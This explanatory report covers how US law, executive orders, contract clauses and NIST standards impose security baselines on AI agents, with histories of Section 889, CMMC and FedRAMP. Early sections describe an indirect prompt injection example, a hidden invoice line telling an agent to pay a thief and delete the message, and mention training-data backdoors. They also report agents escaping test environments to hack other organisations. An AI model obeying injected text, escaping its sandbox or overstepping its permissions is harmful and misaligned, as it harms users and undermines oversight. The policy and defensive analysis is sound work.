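# Setting security requirements for AI systems by legislation and by executive policy

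## What security requirements for AI are and who can impose them

A security requirement for an AI system is an obligation to protect the system, and anything it can access, against attack and misuse. It can apply to the company that trains a model, a company that builds a product around the model, or the organisation that uses the product. A baseline security requirement sets the minimum that every covered system or supplier must meet. Governments create baselines through legislation, orders to their own agencies, and terms in their purchasing contracts.

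The European Union and China put security duties for AI into general legislation, while the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia began with voluntary codes. Congress has passed no general law on AI security, so the United States sets requirements through presidential orders, purchasing terms and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress passes every year. A provision that begins in the NDAA as a narrow instruction to the Pentagon can become a standing rule for its suppliers.

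Security in this sense is narrower than safety. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, uses "AI safety" for work such as building human values into a model and "AI security" for protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. It describes federal policy as moving from safety to security. The distinction is less clear for AI agents, because an agent can break into a computer even if nobody has attacked the agent.

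### Why agents need rules of their own

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, accounts or networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes the technical standards many rules refer to, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model access to tools. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other programs, such as faulty login checks, and asked about the dangers that come from the model.

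The best known of these is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A conventional program has a fairly firm boundary between its code and the data it processes, but a language model has no comparable boundary. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an incoming email as one sequence of words, and has to infer which of them carry authority. Developers now train models to rank their sources of instruction, which makes a model less likely to follow the wrong source but doesn't rule it out.

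The damage a successful injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, two of the agency's identity specialists, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, described agents that try many routes to a goal at machine speed, and warned that with broad access they may delete whole datasets or codebases. Tight permissions offer limited protection, since an agent may find a forgotten password and use it to gain further access. Fisher and Galluzzo also found that people commonly give agents their own passwords. A bank, for example, then cannot distinguish the agent from its customer, and because the log records the agent's actions as the customer's, nobody can prove in a dispute who did what.

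Other risks arise at the developer, before anyone deploys an agent. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's monitoring. An attacker who slips material into the training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. An auditor cannot find a backdoor by reading the weights as one reads source code, because weights are not human-readable.

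NIST's call for evidence included the risk that an uncompromised model, with no attacker involved, may pursue its goal in a way that breaks security. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that several AI companies had disclosed such cases by August, in which agents escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a machine learning company.

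### What a baseline would demand of one agent

A small company's bookkeeper might give an AI agent an email account and a payment tool so that it can read and pay invoices as they arrive. A thief could then send an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should pay a different account and delete the message. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's own password and has all the bookkeeper's rights, the payment goes through and the bank's records show that the bookkeeper sent it.

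A baseline for this agent would contain roughly the following.

- The agent has an identity of its own, tied to the bookkeeper but distinct, so that the bank can tell the two apart. Its credentials expire quickly, and a stolen one soon becomes useless.
- It has the least privilege that the job allows: one mailbox, and payments up to a ceiling to bank accounts already on file. This item alone would have stopped the theft.
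- A log that the agent cannot alter shows what it read, what it did and on whose authority. After an injection the investigator needs the record of what it read, because that is where the doctored invoice will turn up.
- A person approves any new payee and any unusually large sum.
- Testers send it booby-trapped invoices before launch, and again whenever the model changes.
- Somebody can halt the agent at once, and the company reports serious incidents to the people affected and to the government.

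*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out the identity, permission and logging items as a plan for a NIST laboratory project. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes testing, shutdown and notification among its ten practices. It is a voluntary guide that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

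Several items are harder to write into a rule than they look. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. This is easy for an agent that pays invoices but hard for one that writes and deploys software. Human approval has a different weakness. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to a trick in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim, worn out, taps "allow". An agent that asks for permission too often trains its user to approve requests without checking them, so a rule that demanded approval for every action would produce little oversight. A commenter on NIST's post raised a problem that neither measure solves. An agent may have a known identity and valid permissions at every step and still move, from tool to tool, away from what its user authorised.

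Which incidents must be reported depends on how the law defines them. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. They count an action that follows from a prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker instructed it. The thief's payment would therefore not be a control incident, though it could still qualify as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A reporting law that copied only this definition would leave out prompt injection, the most familiar attack on agents.

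A baseline also has to assign each requirement to the party that can meet it. The bookkeeper's company controls the permissions and the logs, but only the model's developer can guard the weights or vet the training data. Depending on the instrument it uses, a government may be able to impose requirements on only one of the two companies.

### The American instruments

The table lists the US instruments in descending order of legal force. Two of the bodies in it issue instructions to the rest of the government: the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and CISA, which looks after the security of civilian federal networks.

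| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Anyone Congress names, private firms included | Fines, court orders or prosecution, as the statute provides | Congress, by a later law; a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Regulation | An agency, under power that a statute gives it | Anyone within that statute's reach | Agency penalties and lawsuits | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; a court |
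| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | The president's authority over officials | The same president or a later one; Congress, where it has power over the subject; a court |
| OMB memorandum | OMB | Federal agencies | Budget review and compulsory reports | OMB or the president |
| CISA directive | CISA | Civilian federal agencies | Deadlines, compulsory reports, pressure from OMB; no fines | CISA or OMB |
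| Contract clause | The purchasing agency, mostly from standard texts | The supplier that signs, and often its subcontractors | Withheld payment, termination, exclusion from future contracts, fraud suits | The agency, for new contracts; both parties, for existing ones |
| Voluntary standard | NIST or an industry body | Nobody, until another instrument adopts it | None of its own | Its publisher |

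A regulation has strong legal force, but it is slow to take effect. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the important ones and only then issue the final text, a process that usually takes more than a year. The same procedure makes the rule harder to repeal, because the agency must go through the steps again and give reasons that will satisfy a court.

A president can issue or rescind an executive order with only a signature. President Biden signed an order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. But agency actions taken under an order can remain in effect after it is rescinded. A regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it, and a signed contract keeps its terms.

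OMB memoranda and CISA directives turn general policy into tasks with deadlines. CISA's power to issue directives comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, so it does not depend on any one president's order. Under the act, those directives do not apply to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026, he therefore gave CISA the job of issuing directives for civilian systems and left military and national security systems to other bodies.

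Contract clauses are the easiest way for the government to bind a private company, because the company agrees to them. Most come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules, or from the Defense Department's supplement to it (DFARS). A supplier that breaches a clause can lose the contract. If it knowingly misstates its security to get paid, it can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. The risk of a suit makes an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement, somewhat credible even when no outsider has checked it. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds its own checks.

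An agency can also set security requirements for a single purchase without making a new rule. Lawrence describes an Army solicitation of August 2026 for agents that would defend its networks automatically. The Army wants a complete audit trail of every action, a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds, and an undo function for commands the agents have already triggered. Administrators must also be able to adjust how confident the system has to be before it responds. These requirements include much of the invoice agent's baseline, and in a contract they would bind only one supplier.

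### How far a president can go alone

Without a statute, a president's authority to dictate how every AI developer guards its weights would be uncertain at best. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court struck the order down by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which held that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

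Orders to federal agencies seldom run into this problem, since the president directs them. To impose requirements on private firms in the United States, presidents have relied mainly on purchasing law and emergency production powers. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington let President Carter use it to hold down contractors' wages and prices. When President Biden used it in 2021 to require COVID-19 vaccination of contractors' staff, three other appeals courts sided with the challengers. Requiring suppliers to secure the AI agents they connect to government networks seems much closer to ordinary purchasing than requiring vaccination does, but that is an argument by analogy, and the requirement would not cover companies that don't sell to the government.

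The production powers come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president prioritise defence orders, allocate materials and collect information from industry. Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and security. The act is better suited to demanding information or priority delivery than to setting permanent rules on how to build an agent.

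Executive Order 14409 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In a briefing, the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The briefing also mentions a much stricter measure, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not name the legal authority for this.

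A president can get results inside the government within weeks. In 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and recordings to show that NASA's leaders pressed staff in October to speed up the change across the agency's communications and digital systems. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted the term by mid-November. That is why NIST's recent papers use the term "SI agents". New vocabulary is far easier to adopt than new access controls, so an order on agent security should not be expected to take effect as fast.

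### The limits on statutes

Congress can bind private developers directly, whether or not they sell to the government, but legislation is slow. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and most bills fail, which makes it attractive to attach a provision to a defence act that passes every year. Even when a bill passes, it rarely contains the technical detail. Members write that covered systems must have "appropriate" protection and leave an agency to decide what that means, which adds months of rulemaking.

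Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to defer to it.

Suppose Congress required security measures for "AI systems that act autonomously", and an agency applied the phrase to the invoice agent, which pays small bills by itself but needs a person's approval for bills above a ceiling. Before 2024, a company that objected had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable. Now it only has to persuade the court that its own reading is better.

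Congress can avoid much of this problem by delegating authority explicitly. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a statute may expressly give an agency discretion to define a term or fill in details. Judges then ask whether the agency stayed within the bounds of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. A provision such as "the Secretary shall define autonomous action by regulation" would therefore make the agency's definition much easier to defend in court. Explicit wording also helps to satisfy *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of major economic and political significance. An agency that stretched an old cybersecurity statute over the whole AI industry would invite the objection that it lacked this authorisation.

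### Why rules borrow from NIST, and what it has written on agents

The law gives NIST the job of conducting research, measurement and the development of best practices for AI, but NIST does not enforce rules against AI developers. Its documents become binding when another body adopts them. The standard example is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of protective measures. Federal agencies must choose the controls for their systems from it, and they use those controls to meet requirements in laws, executive orders and directives.

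When a law borrows from a NIST document, legislators do not have to specify details such as the lifetime of an access token, companies get a text they have had a chance to comment on, and NIST can revise its work without a vote in Congress. However, a federal regulation that incorporates an outside document adopts one particular edition, and a later edition applies only after the agency amends the regulation. That delay is tolerable for door locks, but it could leave a rule for AI agents several generations of technology behind.

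At the start of 2026, NIST had guidance on attacks against AI models and its own research on hijacked agents, but it was still asking the public which controls agents need, in a call for evidence that closed on 9 March. In their concept paper, which was open for comment until 2 April, Booth and colleagues propose adapting existing identity standards, including OAuth, which issues limited permissions to software, and SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity. The final product would be a practice guide with worked examples that NIST builds from commercially available products. It would cover agents that an organisation runs on its own systems, such as the bookkeeper's agent. It would leave for later the agents that come from untrusted outsiders, such as a stranger's shopping agent that visits the company's website.

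Also in February, NIST brought its work together under the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which combines voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity. Fisher and Galluzzo's August post drew on comments on the concept paper and described the project's publications as still planned.

NIST published more often in the autumn. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which software presents in place of a password (NIST, 2026). The joint guide with the NSA and CISA followed in October. Late that month, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that Fisher and Galluzzo had begun. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and said that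 NIST planned to update its general incident response guidelines. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and the corresponding defences, with comments open until 18 December.

In early December 2026, an official writing a binding security baseline for AI agents could therefore cite final text on access tokens and a mature catalogue of general controls. For problems specific to agents, such as injected instructions or an agent that exceeds its task, the official would have to draw on drafts and voluntary advice.

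## Three US security rules that passed through the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year since 1961, and in January 2021 it enacted one over President Trump's veto. Letting the act fail would be awkward because it authorises military construction projects one by one and renews special pay for troops that would otherwise expire each December. Members whose bills are unlikely to pass both chambers therefore try to attach them to the defence bill, since colleagues who dislike an addition will seldom vote down the whole act to stop it.

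Much of what passes through the defence bill has little to do with the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2026 included the BIOSECURE Act, which bars all federal agencies from contracting with biotechnology companies that the government links to foreign adversaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Three older security rules also went through the defence bill: a ban on equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies, the CMMC checks on defence contractors, and FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. These three are the closest American models for a rule on AI agents. One took effect the day the president signed it, while another took almost six years to reach contracts.

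### From committee draft to contract clause

A defence act is named for the fiscal year it covers, which begins on 1 October of the previous year, though Congress often finishes the act late. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a draft in the spring or summer. The U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates from 13 May 2026 and came out of committee on 15 June, the same day as the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A sponsor who gets a provision into the committee draft has an advantage, because opponents then need enough votes to remove it.

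Sponsors who miss that chance can offer an amendment on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which of the many hundreds of proposals will get a vote, and leaders bundle the uncontroversial ones into blocks. The Senate usually needs every member's consent to take up a package of amendments, so a single senator can hold up the package.

Negotiators then have to merge the two versions. The standard method is a conference committee with members from both chambers, but Congress did not set one up for the 2026 act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Instead, leaders of the two armed services committees settled the text among themselves. They released it on 7 December 2025, and the House passed it three days later by 312 votes to 112, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025). The president signed it on 18 December,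 eleven days after its release. MeriTalk put the final text at more than 3,000 pages. Few members can have read a given security provision closely in that time, which helps a sponsor whose provision is in the text.

The negotiators can also drop a provision without a public vote. President Trump and leading Republicans wanted the 2026 act to override state laws on AI, but MeriTalk reported that the compromise left this out after strong opposition from both parties. A must-pass bill seems to work best for provisions with a strong backer and no powerful opponents.

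After the president signs the bill, most provisions still bind only the government. The Pentagon has to turn an instruction about suppliers into a clause in its procurement rules (the DFARS), or the government has to amend the government-wide rules (the FAR). Some provisions set a deadline for this. Section 814 of the 2026 act, on how the Pentagon calculates profit on certain contracts, gave it 120 days. A contracting officer then puts the clause into a request for bids, and it binds the company that signs the contract.

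When the text is vague, the agency's lawyers consult the joint explanatory statement that the negotiators publish with it. Greenberg Traurig points out that Section 5 of the 2026 act gives this statement the same standing as one from a conference committee. The statement may carry more weight since *Loper Bright*, because judges no longer have to defer to the agency and will look elsewhere for evidence of what Congress meant.

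### Which provisions last

Provisions in the same act can last for very different lengths of time. Some apply only to one year's funds. Section 1508 of the 2026 act, for example, forbids the Pentagon to use that year's funds to weaken the authority of the commander of US Cyber Command, so Congress must repeat the ban in the next act to continue the protection.

Other provisions carry a sunset, a date on which they end. Akin Gump describes a section that protects several Pentagon testing programmes, including one that assesses cybersecurity, until 30 September 2027. A sunset makes a later Congress review the rule, but the rule can also lapse through inattention or an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives legal protection to companies that share data about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025. A stopgap spending law revived it until the end of January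 2026, and the negotiators of the defence act left out a longer renewal.

The most durable provisions amend the United States Code, the official compilation of permanent federal law, and set no end date. But amendments to the code can expire. Section 867 of the 2026 act, for example, added powers to the permanent statute on the Pentagon's industrial base fund, and those powers end on 31 December 2035.

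A provision can also last without amending the code. Section 889, the Huawei ban, is a free-standing section that the code's editors print as a note, and it has the same legal force as the numbered sections around it. A drafter who wants a lasting rule has to leave out an end date and impose a continuing duty. An instruction to design a programme can remain law for decades, but the agency may have no further duty under it once it has designed the programme.

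The 2026 act codified several existing measures, meaning that it wrote them into statute. One section wrote a DFARS restriction on critical minerals into law, to take effect five years after enactment, so the Pentagon can no longer drop it through rulemaking alone. Another gave a statutory basis to Project Spectrum, a free Pentagon service that helps small suppliers with cybersecurity. The service had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

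### The ban on Huawei equipment

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security directed civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Three months later Congress put a government-wide Kaspersky ban into the defence act for fiscal 2018. The department could have withdrawn its directive at any time, but not the statute.

In January 2018 Representative Mike Conaway introduced a separate bill to stop agencies from contracting with companies that used equipment from Huawei or ZTE, China's two largest makers of telecommunications gear. The bill did not advance on its own, but its main idea became section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019. The Senate had also voted to restore penalties on ZTE that the administration had agreed to lift, but negotiators removed that provision. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018.

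From 13 August 2019, Section 889 barred agencies from buying equipment or services that relied on covered equipment as a substantial or essential component. From 13 August 2020, it also barred them from contracting with companies that used such equipment themselves. Besides Huawei and ZTE, the section names the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and it lets the defence secretary add companies with ties to the Chinese government.

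The ban on use covers a contractor's equipment whether or not it is used for government work. A catering firm with a government contract may break the rule by running its office network on a Huawei router, even if the router carries only the firm's own payroll data. There are exceptions, for example for equipment that can neither redirect nor read the data passing through it. The ban on use applies only to the company that holds the government contract, but the ban on supplying covered equipment also applies to its subcontractors.

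The purchasing agencies wrote the contract clauses under pressure from these dates. They published the clause for the first ban on the day it took effect, and the clause for the second on 14 July 2020, thirty days before that ban took effect. Both were interim rules, which bind companies before the agency has dealt with public comments. In June 2019 Russell Vought, then acting director of OMB, had asked Congress to give contractors two more years before the ban on use began. Congress did not grant the delay, and the administration could not move the date itself. The Pentagon obtained a waiver from the director of national intelligence for low-risk purchases, but it initially lasted only until 30 September 2020.

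Enforcement relies heavily on what suppliers report. A bidder states whether it uses covered equipment after a "reasonable inquiry", which does not have to include an audit. If it finds some later, it must tell the government within one business day. A bidder that makes a false statement can lose the contract or face a fraud suit, but the government does not routinely send inspectors. This works tolerably well for a ban on named brands, since a company can usually find out who made its router. It is harder for a company to find out whether 110 security measures work properly.

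Huawei sued in March 2019, arguing that Congress had singled it out for punishment without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, and the ban remained in force.

### CMMC and the suspended outside checks

Defence contractors had security rules long before CMMC. Since October 2016 a DFARS clause has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret, to apply 110 security requirements from NIST. They had until the end of 2017 to comply, and they mostly reported their own compliance.

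The Pentagon's inspector general reported in July 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the requirements, a finding that GAO presents as the origin of CMMC. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. Ten companies are a tiny sample from a supply base of about 200,000, and the auditors may not have chosen them at random. But if half of all contractors had been compliant, the chance of ten randomly chosen contractors all failing would have been about one in a thousand.

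CMMC was meant to check whether contractors did what they had already promised, and it has three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an accredited private assessor, every three years |
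| 3 | The most sensitive controlled information | 110 plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 and published drafts that autumn, before Congress acted. President Trump signed the defence act for fiscal 2020 on 20 December 2019. Section 1648 required the Pentagon to develop a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for the security of its suppliers by 1 February 2020. Congress listed third-party certification as one of several possible elements and did not say when contracts had to require it. The Pentagon published version 1.0 of CMMC on 31 January 2020, one day before the deadline.

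Getting the framework into contracts was much slower. An interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 required many contractors to file a self-assessment score and started a small certification trial. Companies objected to the cost and complexity, and in November 2021 the Pentagon stopped the trial and announced a simpler version of the programme. It issued the final rule for that version in October 2024, but needed a separate purchasing rule before it could use the programme in ordinary contracts.

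By then President Trump had ordered agencies to find ten old rules to repeal for each new one. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quoted a Pentagon official, Stacy Bostjanick, who still had "a hope and a prayer" of finishing by the middle of 2025. The Pentagon published the purchasing rule in September, and CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts on 10 November 2025.

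The first of four phases relied on self-assessment. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get a certificate from a private assessor before winning a contract. On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the official announcement, kept the self-assessments, halted all later milestones and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. The existing duty to protect the information did not change.

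In the memorandum behind the decision, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supply base quickly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). She also said there were too few assessors to finish by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

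The department had a strong case that there were too few assessors. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Clark Hill's *DoW Suspends the Nov 10, 2026 CMMC Phase 2 Deadline* (2026) compared about 100 assessment organisations with more than 100,000 companies in the supply base. Not all of those companies would have needed an outside certificate, but if only a tenth did, each organisation would have had about a hundred to examine. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, and GAO replied that frequent waivers might defeat the purpose of the assessments.

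The argument about cost is more tangled, because the published figures measure different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, published with the 2021 redesign | $4,042 to $117,768 | One assessment, depending on its type |
| Pentagon, for a small company at Level 2 | About $102,000 | The first outside assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor and the company's own preparation |
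| Small Business Administration | Up to about $594,000 | Total cost for one company |
| Pentagon, internal | Over $7 billion a year | Later phases, for all small and mid-sized businesses together |

The Pentagon's $102,000 estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, reasoning that contractors should have met them by the end of 2017. The larger figure from the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, appears to include much of that work. If the two estimates are at all comparable, the outside assessment accounts for roughly a sixth of the highest total. Suspending the assessment would still leave the other five-sixths of the cost for any company that intends to obey the clause it has signed. CSIS similarly argues that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with that of the security itself.

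Small firms have objections that this distinction does not address. CSIS reports that large contractors were demanding Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not need controlled information, in case they received some later. A newcomer has to pay for new systems and an assessment before it wins its first contract, while an established supplier may already have both. Bostjanick expected contractors to pass the cost on to the government, but a company on a fixed-price contract can do so only in its next bid. Kelly Loeffler, the head of the Small Business Administration, put the number of small businesses affected at more than 100,000 in GovConWire.

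The department asked for comments, and Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports over 1,100 responses totalling more than 10,000 pages. Because the respondents chose to write in, majority support among them is weak evidence of what contractors in general think. Their comments also complicate the department's reasoning. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries that covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence suppliers. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion over which information they had to protect. Most of these problems come from the underlying requirements, which the pause did not change.

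The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks and that self-assessment had already failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the inspector general's audits support its view. In an interview reported by DefenseScoop, Davies said that how to prove suppliers were following federal policy was "still something that we need to resolve".

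Most respondents to a Redspin survey already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most companies. But a company that has already paid for the work has some reason to finish, particularly if its larger customers still ask for the certificate.

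On 10 November, contractors were still on self-assessment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) had reported in late October that the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security schemes and perhaps a narrower restart of the second phase. None had been approved, and there was no new deadline. Clark Hill had noted in July that officials had not ruled out cancelling the whole programme.

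The department needed only a memorandum to do this. According to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the memorandum told contracting officers to delete the outside assessments from requests for bids as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before extending them. The department could stop applying the expensive part of its regulation within a day, even if it formally repealed that part much later or never. Section 1648 did little to prevent this, because Congress had asked for a framework and the Pentagon had supplied one.

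Congress has also been inconsistent. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to reduce duplicate and contract-specific cybersecurity rules by 1 June 2026, six weeks before the suspension. Then in June the Senate's armed services committee proposed grants of up to $100,000 each for small and new suppliers, up to $50 million in total, according to iQuasar's *Senate NDAA Proposes a CMMC Grant Program*. That would fund 500 companies at the maximum grant. The grants would cover only the direct costs of the outside assessment, which the Pentagon suspended a month later.

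### FedRAMP, the programme that became a statute

Before the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a company that sold the same cloud service to ten agencies could face ten separate security reviews. Under FedRAMP, the provider goes through one assessment against a set of NIST controls, and other agencies reuse the results when they decide whether to allow the service on their systems.

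OMB created FedRAMP with a memorandum of 8 December 2011. The programme began work in June 2012, and agencies had until June 2014 to ensure that the cloud services they already used met its requirements. The memorandum bound only agencies, but a provider that wanted their business had to go through the FedRAMP process. This normally applies to an AI model that a company sells to agencies as a cloud service too. The Pentagon extended FedRAMP's requirements through the same DFARS clause that CMMC assessments check. Under that clause, a contractor that stores controlled information in an outside cloud must choose one that meets FedRAMP's moderate standard or an equivalent.

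A December 2019 GAO audit, *Cloud Computing Security*, found that 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed did not always use FedRAMP. One of the 15 had 90 cloud services outside the programme, and the other 14 had 157 in total. The audit also found that OMB, which had issued the requirement, was not effectively monitoring compliance.

Representative Gerry Connolly spent years trying to put FedRAMP into law. The House passed his bills in February 2020 and January 2021, both without a recorded vote, but neither passed the Senate. The text became law as section 5921 of the defence act for fiscal 2023, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022. Few people had opposed it, but the Senate had not made time for it until it was included in the defence bill.

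Putting FedRAMP into statute changed its legal position more than its daily work. OMB could have withdrawn the 2011 memorandum at any time, but it cannot abolish a programme established by Congress. The statute also requires agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, which makes it harder for a cautious security office to insist on a new one. OMB still writes the detailed policy, and it replaced the 2011 memorandum in July 2024.

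Unless Congress renews it, the protection ends on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment, when the 2022 text removes the FedRAMP sections from the United States Code. OMB could presumably continue the programme by memorandum after that date, as it did for the first eleven years, but a later OMB could then end it the same way.

### From enactment to binding effect

| Rule | Enacted | Start of binding effect | Interval |
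|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, ban on buying | 13 August 2018 | 13 August 2019 | 1 year |
| Section 889, ban on contractors' own use | 13 August 2018 | 13 August 2020 | 2 years |
| CMMC, self-assessment | 20 December 2019 | 10 November 2025 | 5 years and almost 11 months |
| CMMC, outside certification as the general rule | 20 December 2019 | Suspended | Almost 7 years so far |
| FedRAMP | 23 December 2022 | 23 December 2022 | None; the OMB memorandum had bound agencies for 11 years |

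How long CMMC took to take effect depends on what one counts. Contractors had to file self-assessment scores under the interim rule of November 2020, eleven months after the act. But those scores mostly put a number on what contractors already claimed. CMMC was meant to check whether the claims were true, and that checking has barely begun.

Section 889 took effect quickly because it was nearly self-executing. Congress named the companies, described the forbidden conduct and fixed the dates, so agencies only had to write the clauses and definitions. When officials found the timetable too tight, they had to ask Congress for more time or use the narrow waivers in the text. Congress left nearly every decision about CMMC to the Pentagon, which had to choose the levels, build a profession of assessors from nothing and complete more than one rulemaking. Each stage gave opponents a new chance to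 object. FedRAMP had developed slowly before Congress took it up, so the statute could apply at once to a programme that already had staff, procedures and customers.

Section 889's ban on five companies was easy to put into a statute because it needs no technical standard. A baseline for AI agents would require suppliers to do things well, such as limiting what an agent can reach and keeping a reliable record of its actions, and Congress can't settle those details in a few paragraphs. But it can set the date the baseline takes effect and leave the content to an agency. The BIOSECURE Act does this only in part. It gives OMB one year to publish its list of companies, but the ban begins only after the government amends the FAR, so a late amendment would delay the ban.

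Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* points out that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to build it into CMMC. The Pentagon would be adding AI requirements to a programme whose most important check it has suspended.

### The proposal for the vulnerability catalogue

A smaller proposal from 2026 follows FedRAMP's path. Security teams around the world refer to known software flaws by their numbers in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Without a shared catalogue, two companies could describe the same flaw under different names, and a customer might not realise that one repair fixed both. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run the catalogue since 1999, and CISA pays for it. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and at the last moment CISA extended it for eleven months.

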